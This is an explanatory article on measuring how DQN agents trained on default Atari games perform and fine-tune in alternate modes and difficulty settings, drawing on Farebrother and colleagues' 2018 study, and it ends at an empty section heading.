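# Testing and fine-tuning DQN agents on alternate Atari game modes and difficulty settings

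## Atari switches, DQN and the question of overfitting

The Atari 2600 is a home video game console released in 1977. Since the early 2010s, researchers have used its games to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. Many of the games come in several variants, which the player selects with switches on the console. For example, a variant may have faster traffic or moving shields. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used these variants to study two questions that the usual Atari experiments leave open. They asked how well an agent that has learned to play a game well can play a slightly changed version, and whether what it learned helps it learn that version.

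*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother and colleagues) builds on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that connects learning agents to Atari games, and on DQN (deep Q-network), an agent from the company DeepMind. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the ALE, and the journal version followed in 2013. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) described a first version of DQN. In February 2015, the journal *Nature* published the version that later researchers took as standard, and *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) marked the publication with an explanation for general readers. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) announced a new release of the ALE that gave agents access to the console's switches. Farebrother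 and his co-authors presented their study at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018 and last revised it on 17 January 2020.

### The console, its switches and the default game

The ALE is built on Stella, an emulator that imitates the console's hardware on a modern computer. Each second of play is 60 frames. At each frame the ALE accepts one of 18 joystick actions (nine stick positions, each with the button up or down) and returns a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, along with a reward, usually the change in the game's score since the last frame. An episode runs from reset to game over, but Bellemare and colleagues cut it off after 18,000 frames, or five minutes of play, if the game was still going.

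A cartridge held two to four kilobytes of code, and that code contains every variant of a game. One switch selects the mode, a numbered variant that may change speeds, sprites or rules. A second switch sets the difficulty, which usually handicaps the player. Machado and colleagues call each pair of a mode and a difficulty a flavor. Mode 1 with difficulty 0 is usually written m1d0, and m0d0 is the default in all four games that Farebrother and colleagues studied.

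The original game designers made the flavors decades before anybody wanted to test a neural network on them. Bellemare and colleagues had wanted an independent party to create a benchmark's tasks, because experimenters who design their own tests may unintentionally favor their own methods. The flavors meet this requirement, as the games themselves do.

For years, researchers trained and scored their agents on the same default game, partly because the ALE started every game in its default mode and difficulty before the 2017 release. The practice also followed from the benchmark's purpose. Bellemare and colleagues wanted to compare the general competence of learning algorithms. To separate training from testing, they tuned the algorithms' settings on five games and then tried the algorithms on fifty others. In each of those fifty games, the agent learned from scratch over 5,000 episodes and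 then played 500 more episodes of the same game with learning switched off. This split can expose an algorithm whose settings suit only the five tuning games, but not a policy that suits only the game in which the agent learned it, since nobody runs the policy anywhere else.

Machado and colleagues later went further and recommended dropping the separate evaluation phase. They argued that researchers should report the average score over the last 100 episodes of training, because an agent ought to perform well while it is learning. That is reasonable for an agent that never stops learning, but it leaves no test phase. Long training times probably reinforced the habit of using the default game. The customary training run lasts 200 million frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed, so researchers are tempted to compare a new method with published scores, which were for the default game.

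### How DQN chooses an action and learns from it

DQN receives only pictures, rewards and a signal that the game is over. It converts each picture to grayscale, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacks the last four that the agent observed. The stack shows which way a car is moving and how fast, which a single picture cannot show.

Machado and colleagues used a frame skip of 5, and Farebrother and his co-authors kept it. The agent sees the screen and picks an action once every five frames, and the emulator repeats that action in between. The agent therefore makes twelve decisions per second of play, and the four stacked pictures span about a quarter of a second.

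The stack then passes through a neural network of five layers. The first three are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, so a pattern such as the front of a car produces the same response wherever it appears on the screen. The 2013 version had only two convolutional layers. The last two layers are fully connected, so every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. The final layer has one output per action, so if the agent has 18 actions, one pass through the network yields 18 numbers.

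Each of these numbers, written Q(s, a), is an estimate of the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays as well as possible afterwards. The total is discounted. Each further decision before a reward multiplies the reward's value by γ, which DQN sets at 0.99, so a point a hundred decisions ahead (a little over eight seconds) counts for about 0.37 now. During training, the program also sets every positive reward to 1 and every negative one to −1. Mnih and colleagues did this so that they could use one learning rate for games with very different scoring, but they acknowledged that it prevents the agent from distinguishing large rewards from small ones.

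Under the ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Without the random actions, it would never learn that an action with a lower estimate was actually better. Machado and colleagues start ε at 1, so that play is entirely random, and lower it to 0.01 over the first million frames.

Learning consists of making the estimates agree with one another. After each decision the program stores a record of four items, the situation s, the action a, the reward r and the next situation s′, in a replay buffer that holds the most recent million. For each update it draws 32 records at random from the buffer and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the squared temporal-difference loss:

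L(θ) = E[(r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ))²]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next situation, and E is the average over records in the buffer. The first two terms inside the bracket form the target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. For a record in which the game ends, the target is r alone. The last term is the network's current estimate.

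The symbol θ⁻ denotes the weights of a second network, the target network, which is an older copy of the first. The program updates this copy only occasionally. Without it, every adjustment to the estimate would also shift the estimate's target, and each could keep driving the other higher.

Suppose the chicken in Freeway, a game about crossing a road, reaches the far side on the action "up" and earns a reward of 1. The network had estimated a value of 2.0 for that action, and the target network's highest estimate for the next situation is 1.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485. The temporal-difference error is therefore 2.485 − 2.0 = 0.485, and the squared loss is about 0.235.

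Suppose the whole network is a single weight, w = 1, that multiplies a single feature of the screen, x = 2, giving the estimate of 2.0. The update adds to the weight the product of a step size, the error and the slope of the estimate with respect to the weight. (The step size absorbs the factor of 2 from differentiating the square.) With a step size of 0.1, the weight increases by 0.1 × 0.485 × 2 = 0.097 to 1.097, and the estimate rises to 2.194, part of the way to the target.

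But the agent also uses the same weight for every other screen. Where x = 3, the estimate has risen from 3 to 3.291, although the agent learned nothing about that screen in particular. A real network has many weights, and the same thing happens with all of them. This lets DQN make sensible estimates for screens it has never encountered, but it can also make those estimates badly wrong.

The replay buffer shapes what the network learns from. Consecutive moments of play are similar, so a network trained on them in order would keep adjusting to whatever had just happened. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose current best action is to move left. Most of its new data then come from the left of the screen, until its preferred direction changes and the data shift too. Sampling randomly from a long stretch of past play evens this out and lets the program use each record many times.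 Still, every record in the buffer comes from one game in one flavor.

### What "overfitting" can mean without a test set

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples with known answers, such as labeled photographs. The experimenter sets some examples aside as a test set and trains on the rest. A model overfits when it fits the training examples much better than the test examples. Typically, its training error keeps falling while its test error stalls or climbs, because it is learning chance features of the training set along with the general patterns. The test examples come from the same source as the training examples but play no part in training, so a model that had learned only the general patterns would do about equally well on both.

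A DQN agent trained on a default game has no separate test set. It gathers its own data by playing, and more play gives more data of the same kind. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that simulators in general are fixed programs whose only noise comes from an initial random seed, and that a learning method with enough data will exhaust that noise. A high score in the default game is therefore like a high score on training examples.

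The term "overfitting" applies only when something differs between training and test, and researchers have chosen different things to change. In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023) keep the task fixed and hold out some recorded transitions. They say an agent overfits when its temporal-difference error is high on those held-out transitions. Bellemare and colleagues change the game but retrain the agent from scratch, which tests the algorithm and its hyperparameters. Farebrother and colleagues keep the learned weights and change the game's flavor, meaning its mode and difficulty setting.

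This last usage stretches the term "overfitting", because a new flavor is a different, though closely related, source of data rather than a fresh sample from the training source. An agent's poor performance there can be described as overfitting to the default, but one can also say that the agent was never trained on anything else. A strict equivalent of a test set would require training on a sample from a population of flavors and testing on the rest, and an agent trained only on m0d0 has a sample of one.

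I think the looser usage nonetheless has content — no: 

it has content on certain conditions. The two flavors must be alike enough that a single policy could play both decently. The screen must show the agent whatever it needs to know about the change. And somebody must check that an agent can learn the new flavor at all, since otherwise a low score there proves nothing about the first round of training. One pattern would bring the case closer to the supervised one: further training raises the score in the default flavor while the same agent's score in the other flavor falls. Farebrother and his co-authors speak of an agent that "overspecializes" to its training environment, which is perhaps the better word.

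### Sticky actions and what they leave untouched

Atari researchers had already seen a cruder form of overfitting. The console has no source of randomness, and the original ALE began every episode in the same state, so the same sequence of actions always led to the same result. An agent could score well by memorizing a good sequence and ignoring the screen. Machado and colleagues demonstrated this with the Brute, an algorithm that mostly remembers the action sequences it has tried and repeats the best one with occasional variations.

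Their remedy was sticky actions. At every frame, with probability 0.25, the emulator repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. If the agent keeps choosing the new action, the delay averages a third of a frame, and with a frame skip of 5 the new action has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing to start before the next decision. But these delays ruin a memorized sequence. If it contains twenty changes of action, the probability that all twenty take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

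When Machado and colleagues turned on sticky actions in Space Invaders, the Brute's average score fell from 1,432 to 148, while DQN's barely changed, from 673 to 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for experiments of this kind, enables sticky actions by default.

Coping with sticky actions does not show that an agent has learned the game in a general way. Sticky actions change which joystick command reaches the emulator and when, but not the speed of the cars, the look of the enemies or the rules. The agent also trains with the same random delays it meets in evaluation, so it has practiced handling them. A policy may react to the screen at every moment, as DQN's evidently does, and still depend on cars moving at exactly the default speed. Testing for this dependence requires changing the cars' speed.

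### Running, retraining and starting over

The switches make that possible. An experimenter can test a trained agent on a new flavor or fine-tune it there.

In zero-shot evaluation, the experimenter runs the trained agent in the new flavor without updating its weights. The score measures how well the old policy carries over.

In fine-tuning, the network starts in the new flavor with weights learned in the old one and continues training on new data. An agent may perform very poorly in zero-shot evaluation and still fine-tune quickly, because its filters may detect cars and chickens well even though the values it assigns to them are wrong. Old weights may also be a worse starting point than random ones, which researchers call negative transfer. Machado and colleagues believed this was less likely between flavors of one game than between different games, since the flavors probably share most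 of their underlying structure, but they did not test this.

The main test of whether the old weights help is to compare the fine-tuned agent with one trained from scratch, meaning from random weights, in the new flavor. If both agents get 10 million frames in the new flavor, the fine-tuned agent has still had all its earlier frames in the default game. Whether it is fair to ignore those frames depends on the question. Someone who already has a default-trained agent can leave them out and ask only how much the next 10 million frames will improve it. If both rounds of training still have to be run, the fair comparison is with an agent trained from scratch in the new flavor for the combined number of frames.

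## Choosing games and flavors for a test

Before testing an agent in a new flavor, an experimenter has to set that flavor in the emulator, which takes a line or two of code, and find out what it changes. The second step is harder because the ALE's documentation lists modes by number without describing them.

### Setting a flavor

The ALE has had calls for setting a game's mode and difficulty, `setMode` and `setDifficulty`, since version 0.6.0, according to *Environment Specifications* by the Farama Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning. An example program on Rust Digger, a website that indexes software packages, loads a game and gets its legal settings with `getAvailableModes` and `getAvailableDifficulties`. It then sets one mode and one difficulty and calls `reset_game` to begin an episode in the chosen flavor. The example is in C++, but the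 Python calls are nearly the same, as the foundation's *Python Interface* explains.

Many researchers reach the ALE through Gymnasium, a common Python interface for learning environments. Once a program has imported the `ale_py` package and registered its games with Gymnasium, the mode and difficulty are arguments of the call that creates a game:

```
gymnasium.make("ALE/Freeway-v5", mode=1, difficulty=0,
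               frameskip=5, full_action_space=True)
```

The last two arguments bring the setup closer to the one that Machado and colleagues used. By default, games with names ending in v5 have sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25, but a frame skip of 4. They also include only the actions that have an effect in the game, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, this reduced set can differ between flavors. This matters for transfer because DQN has one output per action. A network with six outputs does not fit a flavor with nine actions, and even if the numbers match, an output may correspond to a different action. Setting `full_action_space=True` gives every flavor the same 18 actions.

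Mode numbers are not always consecutive and do not always start at 0. Breakout's twelve modes are numbered 0, 4, 8 and so on up to 44, so mode 12 is the fourth. Battle Zone and Centipede have no m0d0, and their default modes are 1 and 22. The published list also contains at least one oddity, since it gives 3 as the only possible difficulty for Backgammon but 0 as the default. It is safer to query the emulator for the available settings than to copy them from a table.

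Breakout episodes also need a time limit, because the ball stays out of play until the player presses the fire button, at the start and again after each lost life. If an agent fails to press it in an unfamiliar flavor, the episode will never end without a limit.

### How many flavors there are

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* reports 48 games with more than one flavor and 414 flavors among them. These numbers follow from an appendix in which Machado and colleagues list the modes and difficulties of 60 games, excluding modes that need two players. Multiplying modes by difficulties for each game and adding the results gives 426 flavors. Twelve of the games have only one flavor each, and removing them leaves 48 games and 414 flavors.

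The Farama Foundation's current list is longer, with 104 games, 78 of which have more than one flavor. Seventy-seven of those have 758 flavors in total. The other, Video Cube, has mode numbers up to 5002, but its entry omits most of them, so the overall total can't be calculated from the list.

All of the growth comes from new games. Among the original 60, the count has fallen slightly, to 46 games and 404 flavors. Krull has gone from four modes to one and Skiing from ten to one, while Pong has gained two difficulties. The figure of 414 describes the 2017 release, so it should be cited with that date.

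Both totals overstate the choice available because the flavors are spread unevenly across games. In the 2017 list, Asteroids has 66 flavors, and Space Invaders and Bank Heist have 32 each, but 28 of the 48 games have four or fewer.

### The flavors in the DQN study

Farebrother and his co-authors used 13 flavors from four games. They trained their agents in the four default flavors and used the other nine as targets. They kept the number small so that they could average over several runs of each, but did not explain why they picked these nine.

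In Freeway, a chicken crosses several lanes of traffic as often as it can before time runs out. It earns a reward each time it reaches the top of the screen, then restarts at the bottom. In Hero, the player moves through a maze to rescue a trapped miner and scores points for clearing obstacles and killing enemies. Each rescue leads to a new maze. In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to keep a ball in play and knock out a wall of bricks. In Space Invaders, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at a grid of aliens and shelters from their fire behind three shields.

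The table sorts the nine targets by how they differ from the default. It follows the descriptions in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, except for Freeway m4d0 and Space Invaders m9d0, where a later description corrects or completes them.

| Flavor | Difference from m0d0 | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | Some vehicles are buses, some lanes hold more vehicles, and all vehicles are faster | Sprites, traffic density, speed |
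| Freeway m1d1 | As m1d0, and a collision sends the chicken back to the start instead of down one lane | As above, plus penalty |
| Freeway m4d0 | Vehicles speed up and slow down | Speed |
| Hero m1d0 | Play begins at level 5 | Starting level |
| Hero m2d0 | Play begins at level 10 | Starting level |
| Breakout m12d0 | Bricks are invisible apart from a brief flash when the ball hits | Visibility |
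| Space Invaders m1d0 | Shields move from side to side | Movement |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | As m1d0, and the player's ship is wider | Movement, sprite size |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | Aliens are hard to see, and shields move | Visibility, movement |

### Whether a good default policy should still work

A low score in a new flavor counts against the agent only if a good policy for the default flavor should also work there, which depends on how the new flavor changes the game.

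Changes of speed and movement are the most favorable case for transfer. Moving up while avoiding cars makes sense in every Freeway flavor. The agent's stacked frames show speed, so a policy that uses this information should cope with faster cars and, less reliably, with cars that change speed after the chicken has stepped out. A policy that has only learned when gaps open in the default traffic will fail. In Space Invaders, moving shields make it ineffective to hide in one place, but the player can aim and dodge as before.

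New sprites also leave the general plan intact. The player still has to avoid a bus as if it were a longer car, and a wider ship needs more room to dodge. Most people would adjust after a glance at the screen. A network may not, because its behavior depends on what its filters respond to, and training without buses could not teach it that buses are dangerous.

The collision penalty is different because it can change which policy is best. Suppose a road has ten lanes, and a hasty chicken gets through each with probability 0.9. In difficulty 0, the default, a failure sends the chicken back one lane, and a crossing takes about 12.3 lane attempts on average. In difficulty 1, a failure sends it back to the start, and the average rises to (0.9⁻¹⁰ − 1)/0.1, or about 18.7 attempts. A careful chicken that waits for gaps gets through each lane with probability 0.99, but each attempt takes 1.4 times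 as long. Measured in the time of one hasty attempt, its average crossing takes 14.3 in difficulty 0 and 14.8 in difficulty 1. The careful chicken is therefore slower than the hasty one in difficulty 0 but faster in difficulty 1.

An agent could therefore see and dodge traffic well in m1d1 and still take too many risks. Going by the published descriptions, it also can't tell m1d1 from m1d0 until the first collision. Freeway's m0d1 flavor changes the penalty but not the traffic, but Farebrother and his co-authors did not use it. In their study, only m1d0 and m1d1 differ in the penalty alone.

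When Breakout's bricks are invisible, the ball and paddle remain in view, so a policy that mainly tracks the ball can keep it in play and should still score. Aiming at the last few bricks is probably harder without remembering where they are. Bellemare says in *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, the 2017 release note for the mode and difficulty switches, that these modes of Breakout require memory. DQN's only memory is its stack of four frames, so it soon loses any record of bricks that flash into view.

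A DQN agent may also do badly in m12d0 because the screen is unfamiliar. It trained with bricks on almost every screen, so with the wall out of view, its estimates may be wrong even for the simple job of meeting the ball. An agent trained from scratch in m12d0 has the same short memory, but the empty screen is familiar to it, so comparing the two helps to separate the effect of memory from that of unfamiliarity.

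According to the published description, Hero's modes 1 and 2 keep the default rules but start the player further into the game. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* reports that an agent trained on the default reaches level 3 and sometimes level 4, and that level 5 adds very few new mechanics. So m1d0 starts just beyond the part of the game the agent has practiced. An agent that has learned how to clear obstacles and find its way through a maze should make some progress there, while one that has learned only particular routes should not. More training in the default game might eventually bring an agent to level 5, but more training in default Breakout would never expose it to invisible bricks, because they don't appear in that mode.

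Level 10 is a harder test. Some of Hero's levels have rooms that are only partly visible, more enemies, and more difficult obstacles, so failure in m2d0 could come from a lack of practice with these as much as from reliance on memorized routes.

### How Space Invaders combines its changes

*Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used modes 0 to 9 of Space Invaders as tasks for an agent to learn one after another. Its description of the modes is more useful to a tester than anything in the official documentation because it reveals a pattern.

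In Space Invaders, mode 1 makes the shields move. In mode 2 the aliens' bombs zigzag as they fall, and mode 3 combines both changes. Mode 4 makes the bombs fall much faster. Modes 5, 6 and 7 repeat modes 1, 2 and 3 with the fast bombs. Mode 8 is the default game with aliens that become invisible, and mode 9 adds invisibility to mode 1.

The mode number is the sum of the values of its changes, where moving shields add 1, zigzagging bombs 2, fast bombs 4 and invisible aliens 8. Mode 7 is 1 + 2 + 4, so it has the first three changes but the aliens stay visible.

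Sun and colleagues describe ten modes, but the ALE also has modes 10 to 15. If the pattern holds, all of these have invisible aliens. Bellemare's remark that the aliens are invisible in "modes 9–16" supports this. The ALE numbers the modes from 0 to 15, so he was probably counting from 1, which would make his range 8 to 15 in the ALE, as the pattern predicts. With the difficulty switch, which widens the ship, the 32 flavors would be every combination of five changes.

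This is a factorial design, which lets an experimenter isolate one change at a time. To measure the effect of moving shields, one can compare mode 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, since only the shields differ within each pair. If the agent's performance drops by a similar amount in all four pairs, moving shields are a problem regardless of how the bombs behave.

The design can also show whether two changes together lower the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. If Sₙ is the score in mode n, the interaction between moving shields and zigzagging bombs is S₃ − S₁ − S₂ + S₀. A hypothetical agent might score 700 in the default mode, 500 with moving shields and 600 with zigzagging bombs. If the effects add up, it should score 400 in mode 3, which has both changes, and the interaction is zero. A score of 250 would give an interaction of −150, meaning that the agent loses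 150 points more than the sum of the two separate drops.

*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* mentions only the hidden aliens in m9d0, but the shields also move in that flavor. A drop in performance from m0d0 to m9d0 may therefore reflect either change or both, which makes m9d0 look like a weaker choice for the study. Mode 8 would have isolated the effect of hiding the aliens. Without mode 8, that effect is best measured by comparing m9d0 with m1d0, since the shields move in both.

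The sources also disagree about how invisible the aliens are. Sun and colleagues write that they disappear for a few frames, but Farebrother and colleagues write that the player cannot fully see them until a bullet strikes. The difference matters for DQN because its four input images could bridge a gap of a few frames, but not a long one. It would help to watch a minute of play before using these modes.

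### Which sprites Freeway's mode 4 has

In Freeway, nearly every step from one mode to the next changes more than one thing. Sun and colleagues describe mode 1 as having heavier and faster traffic, with trucks in one lane. (Farebrother and his co-authors call these vehicles buses.) Mode 2 has faster trucks and still more traffic, and mode 3 puts trucks in every lane. Mode 4, with its varying speeds, is therefore especially valuable as a test of a single factor, but Farebrother and his co-authors describe it in two incompatible ways.

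In their summary of the flavors, they describe mode 4 as "almost identical to Mode 1", except that vehicles can switch between two speeds. In their discussion of the results, however, they write that m4d0 has exactly the same sprites as the default and differs only in that some cars speed up and slow down. An agent moving from the default to m4d0 meets changing speeds under both descriptions, but it also meets buses and heavier traffic if the summary is right.

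The later description favors the discussion. Sun and colleagues state that mode 4 has no trucks, and they describe mode 5 as mode 1 with changing speeds and some vehicles in tight groups. Mode 5 thus fits the summary's account much better, and mode 4 is best understood as the default's cars with changing speeds. (They call the changes random, but on this console they must follow from the program and the player's actions.)

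The sprites in mode 4 are better established than the amount of traffic. Sun and colleagues say only that mode 4 has traffic similar to that of earlier modes, which could mean the light traffic of mode 0 or something heavier. Repeating the single best action scores 23.0 in the default, 7.5 in m4d0 and 5.0 in m1d0, which suggests that mode 4 is a bigger change than the phrase "same sprites" implies. Changing speeds alone might explain the drop, but so might extra cars. It would be rash to assume that m4d0 changes only one factor until someone has counted the cars.

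### The case for ready-made flavors, and its limit

An experimenter could avoid such puzzles by writing new variants of a game. In 2018, for example, Witty and colleagues proposed an adjustable version of the Atari game Amidar. Farebrother and his co-authors prefer the original flavors because they cover many games and are free of experimenter's bias, since their designers only wanted to entertain human players.

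This argument is sound for how the flavors were made, but it does not cover how they were chosen. A researcher who picks nine targets out of several hundred can still pick, even without meaning to, the ones that suit a hypothesis. The four games in the study have 77 flavors in all, counting the defaults, and the published reasons do not explain why the study used mode 9 of Space Invaders rather than mode 8, or m1d1 of Freeway rather than m0d1. Researchers could remove this freedom by testing every flavor of one game, fixing the list before training any agent, or drawing the list at random.

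The case for flavors also rests on their similarity. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* argues that flavors of one game cannot differ much, and that only a few underlying variables change, because they share a cartridge and run on a console with very little memory. (The paper gives the memory as 2 kilobytes, but it is 128 bytes, which strengthens the argument.) Machado and colleagues expected less negative transfer because of this similarity.

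But even a tightly limited program can produce large differences between flavors. Very little code may be needed to stop drawing the bricks in Breakout, yet this change makes the game call for memory. Some changes also don't fit the test as Farebrother and his co-authors describe it, in which agents should ignore differences in what they observe while the underlying dynamics stay much the same. Of the nine target flavors, only Breakout m12d0 changes just what the agent sees. Hero's two flavors put the agent in new mazes, and the other six change how objects move. One of those six also changes the penalty for a collision.

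The switches have a fixed set of positions, so an experimenter cannot adjust the size of a change gradually, for example by making Freeway's traffic 5% faster, then 10%, to find the speed at which a policy fails. There is also no agreed way to measure the size of a change. For environments that share the same states and actions, Sun and colleagues propose defining the distance between two environments as the distance between their optimal action values or between their optimal policies.

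These two versions can give different results. Suppose that at some point in Freeway "up" is worth 2.0 and "wait" 1.5, and that in another flavor the values are 1.0 and 0.5. Both values have dropped by 1.0, but "up" is still the best action. If the values instead go from 2.0 and 1.9 to 1.9 and 2.0, each has changed by only 0.1, but the best action is now "wait". Nobody knows the optimal values for these games, so an experimenter would have to use estimates from trained agents, and the measured distance would then depend partly on how well those agents had learned.

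One agent's losses are hard to compare across flavors. If an agent copes with m4d0 and fails in m1d0, it may handle buses badly, or m1d0 may simply be further from the default. Comparing two agents in the same flavor avoids this problem, because both face the same change.

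## Measuring how a default-trained agent does in a new flavor

A score of 15.8 in Freeway's m4d0 could be a failure or close to the best anyone can do. To interpret it, an experimenter has to know how the agent was trained, how it was tested and what other players score in the same flavor.

### Training and testing the agent

Farebrother and colleagues trained each agent in m0d0 for 50 million frames, or 9.6 days of play at normal speed. The agent acted once every five frames, so it made 10 million decisions. The program updated the network after every fourth decision, for a total of 2.5 million updates. Each update used 32 records, so the program used each record about eight times on average.

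They counted frames because, as Machado and colleagues point out, counting episodes can distort a comparison. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that improves early gets more practice per episode and extends its lead. Comparing frame counts across papers also takes some care, because with a frame skip of 4, the same 50 million frames would contain 12.5 million decisions.

After training, the experimenters stopped updating the agent and had it play 100 episodes in the target flavor. It still made a random move in about 1% of its decisions. In Breakout, these moves can put the ball in play. Half of the 18 actions press the fire button, so a random press comes about every 200 decisions, or every 17 seconds.

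They repeated the whole procedure five times and averaged the results. Averaging over the 100 episodes reduces the effect of luck within a run, such as a badly timed sticky action. Only more training runs can reduce the effect of luck in training, where different initial weights and early experiences can produce quite different agents.

The agent had all 18 actions in every flavor. This keeps the network's outputs aligned across flavors and avoids telling the agent which actions matter in a particular game. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) also gives reproducibility as a reason, because the reduced action set for some games changed between versions of the standard Atari library, which made one Breakout result hard to reproduce.

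The agent also got no signal when it lost a life. The 2015 version of DQN ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life, which can teach an agent to avoid dying. But a count of lives is game-specific information, and agents that receive it have an advantage over those that don't. Sticky actions stayed on throughout.

Many researchers report the score of the best network they saved during training. Machado and colleagues object that the highest of many noisy scores is biased upward and hides unstable learning. Choosing the network that does best in the target flavor also undermines a zero-shot test, because the choice uses results from that flavor. Farebrother and colleagues did not select the best run or the best point in training.

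The protocol they followed also ends an episode after five minutes of play, which would make the drop look smaller in some games. Toromanoff and colleagues note that in easy games such as Atlantis a good agent never dies, so its score grows roughly in line with the time allowed. Suppose a default-trained agent dies after one minute in a new flavor of such a game, while an agent trained in that flavor survives indefinitely. Raising the limit from five minutes to 30 would multiply the second agent's score by about six and leave the first agent's unchanged. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend replacing the fixed limit with a rule that ends an episode after five minutes without a reward. That rule would suit tests in unfamiliar flavors, where agents are more likely to get stuck.

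Details like these can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no life signal. On a scale where a random player scores 0% and the human world record is 100%, its median score was 2.61%, compared with 4.20% in the original publication. This 1.59-point difference is nearly as large as the 1.8-point gap between Rainbow and DQN when both train under the same rules. Most games had a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain, but comparing zero-shot scores from papers with different protocols would be unwise.

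### Zero-shot scores in nine flavors

The agents had learned the default games properly. After 50 million frames, their average scores in three games were close to those Machado and colleagues report for the same amount of training: 31.4 against 31.7 in Freeway, 72.5 against 75.1 in Breakout, and 698.8 against 686.6 in Space Invaders. The Hero scores differed more, at 9,034.4 against 11,564.0, but in that game both groups' runs varied by thousands of points.

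The table gives the same agents' zero-shot scores in the nine target flavors, next to the scores of agents trained from scratch in each flavor for 50 million frames. Standard deviations are in parentheses.

| Flavor | From scratch | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 4.8 (9.3) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Freeway m1d1 | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) |
| Freeway m4d0 | 29.9 (0.7) | 15.8 (1.0) |
| Hero m1d0 | 1,425.2 (1,755.1) | 82.1 (89.3) |
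| Hero m2d0 | 326.1 (130.4) | 33.9 (38.7) |
| Breakout m12d0 | 67.6 (32.4) | 43.4 (11.1) |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 753.6 (31.6) | 258.9 (88.3) |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 698.5 (31.3) | 140.4 (61.4) |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 518.0 (16.7) | 179.0 (75.1) |

The drop in score varies widely by flavor. In Breakout, agents trained only with visible bricks scored almost two-thirds as much as agents trained from scratch without visible bricks. In Freeway's m4d0, default-trained agents scored a little over half as much as agents trained from scratch in that flavor. In the other two Freeway flavors they almost never got the chicken across the road, and in Hero they scored at most about a tenth as much as agents trained from scratch.

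*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* concludes that DQN's policies struggle to generalize even to small variations. This holds for most of the nine flavors, but it fits Breakout poorly. The size of the performance drop elsewhere depends heavily on how it is measured.

### Comparing the agent with one repeated action

Dividing the zero-shot score by the scratch score can overstate an agent's skill, because some points take no skill to earn. In Space Invaders, for example, a player can score by firing without looking at the screen. Farebrother and colleagues measured the score from such blind play by repeating each of the 18 actions throughout a game, except for the usual 1% of random moves, and reported the highest score as "Best Action". They offered it as a crude measure of a flavor's complexity, but it is also a useful baseline for judging transfer.

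With this constant-action baseline as zero and the scratch score as 100%, the normalized score is

(zero-shot − constant) / (scratch − constant)

In Freeway's m4d0, repeating the best action scores 7.5, so the default-trained agent gets (15.8 − 7.5) / (29.9 − 7.5), or 37%.

| Flavor | Constant action | Zero-shot as share of scratch | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 5.0 | 4% | not meaningful |
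| Freeway m1d1 | 4.2 | undefined | not meaningful |
| Freeway m4d0 | 7.5 | 53% | 37% |
| Hero m1d0 | 75.8 | 6% | 0.5% |
| Hero m2d0 | 12.0 | 10% | 7% |
| Breakout m12d0 | 1.8 | 64% | 63% |
| Space Invaders m1d0 | 192.6 | 34% | 12% |
| Space Invaders m1d1 | 180.9 | 20% | −8% |
| Space Invaders m9d0 | 174.6 | 35% | 1% |

Comparing the agent with a policy that repeats one action changes little in Breakout, where that policy earns almost nothing. In Space Invaders, however, the agent plays about as well as such a policy in m9d0, even though it had seemed to keep a third of its ability there.

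In m1d1 the agent even scores below the constant action, 140.4 against 180.9, although chance could account for the difference. The standard error of the zero-shot average over five runs is 27.5 (the standard deviation divided by √5), and the shortfall of 40.5 is only about one and a half times that. The published standard deviation for the constant action, 101.9, seems too large to be variation between runs, because a policy that never learns should give nearly the same average over any 100 episodes. It looks more like variation between single episodes, in which case the average of 180.9 is quite precise.

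The constant action has an unfair advantage because the experimenters chose it after trying all 18 actions in the target flavor, where the default-trained agent had no practice. This hardly matters in Freeway, because the player can score only by moving up, so the best constant action would have been the same in the default flavor.

The trained agent does surprisingly badly in Freeway's m1d0. It makes 0.2 crossings per episode, while an agent that always moves up makes 5.0. Failing to recognize buses can't explain this by itself, since the agent that always moves up also ignores them. The trained agent must be spending most of its time waiting or retreating, or else timing its moves worse than if it ignored the traffic.

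Another way to measure the default-trained agent is to compare its zero-shot score with the score of an agent trained from scratch in the new flavor. Default-trained agents scored higher than agents trained from scratch for 10 million frames in Breakout's m12d0 (43.4 against 17.7) and Freeway's m4d0 (15.8 against 4.4), but lower in Hero's m1d0 (82.1 against 326.9).

### Why training from scratch does not set the upper limit

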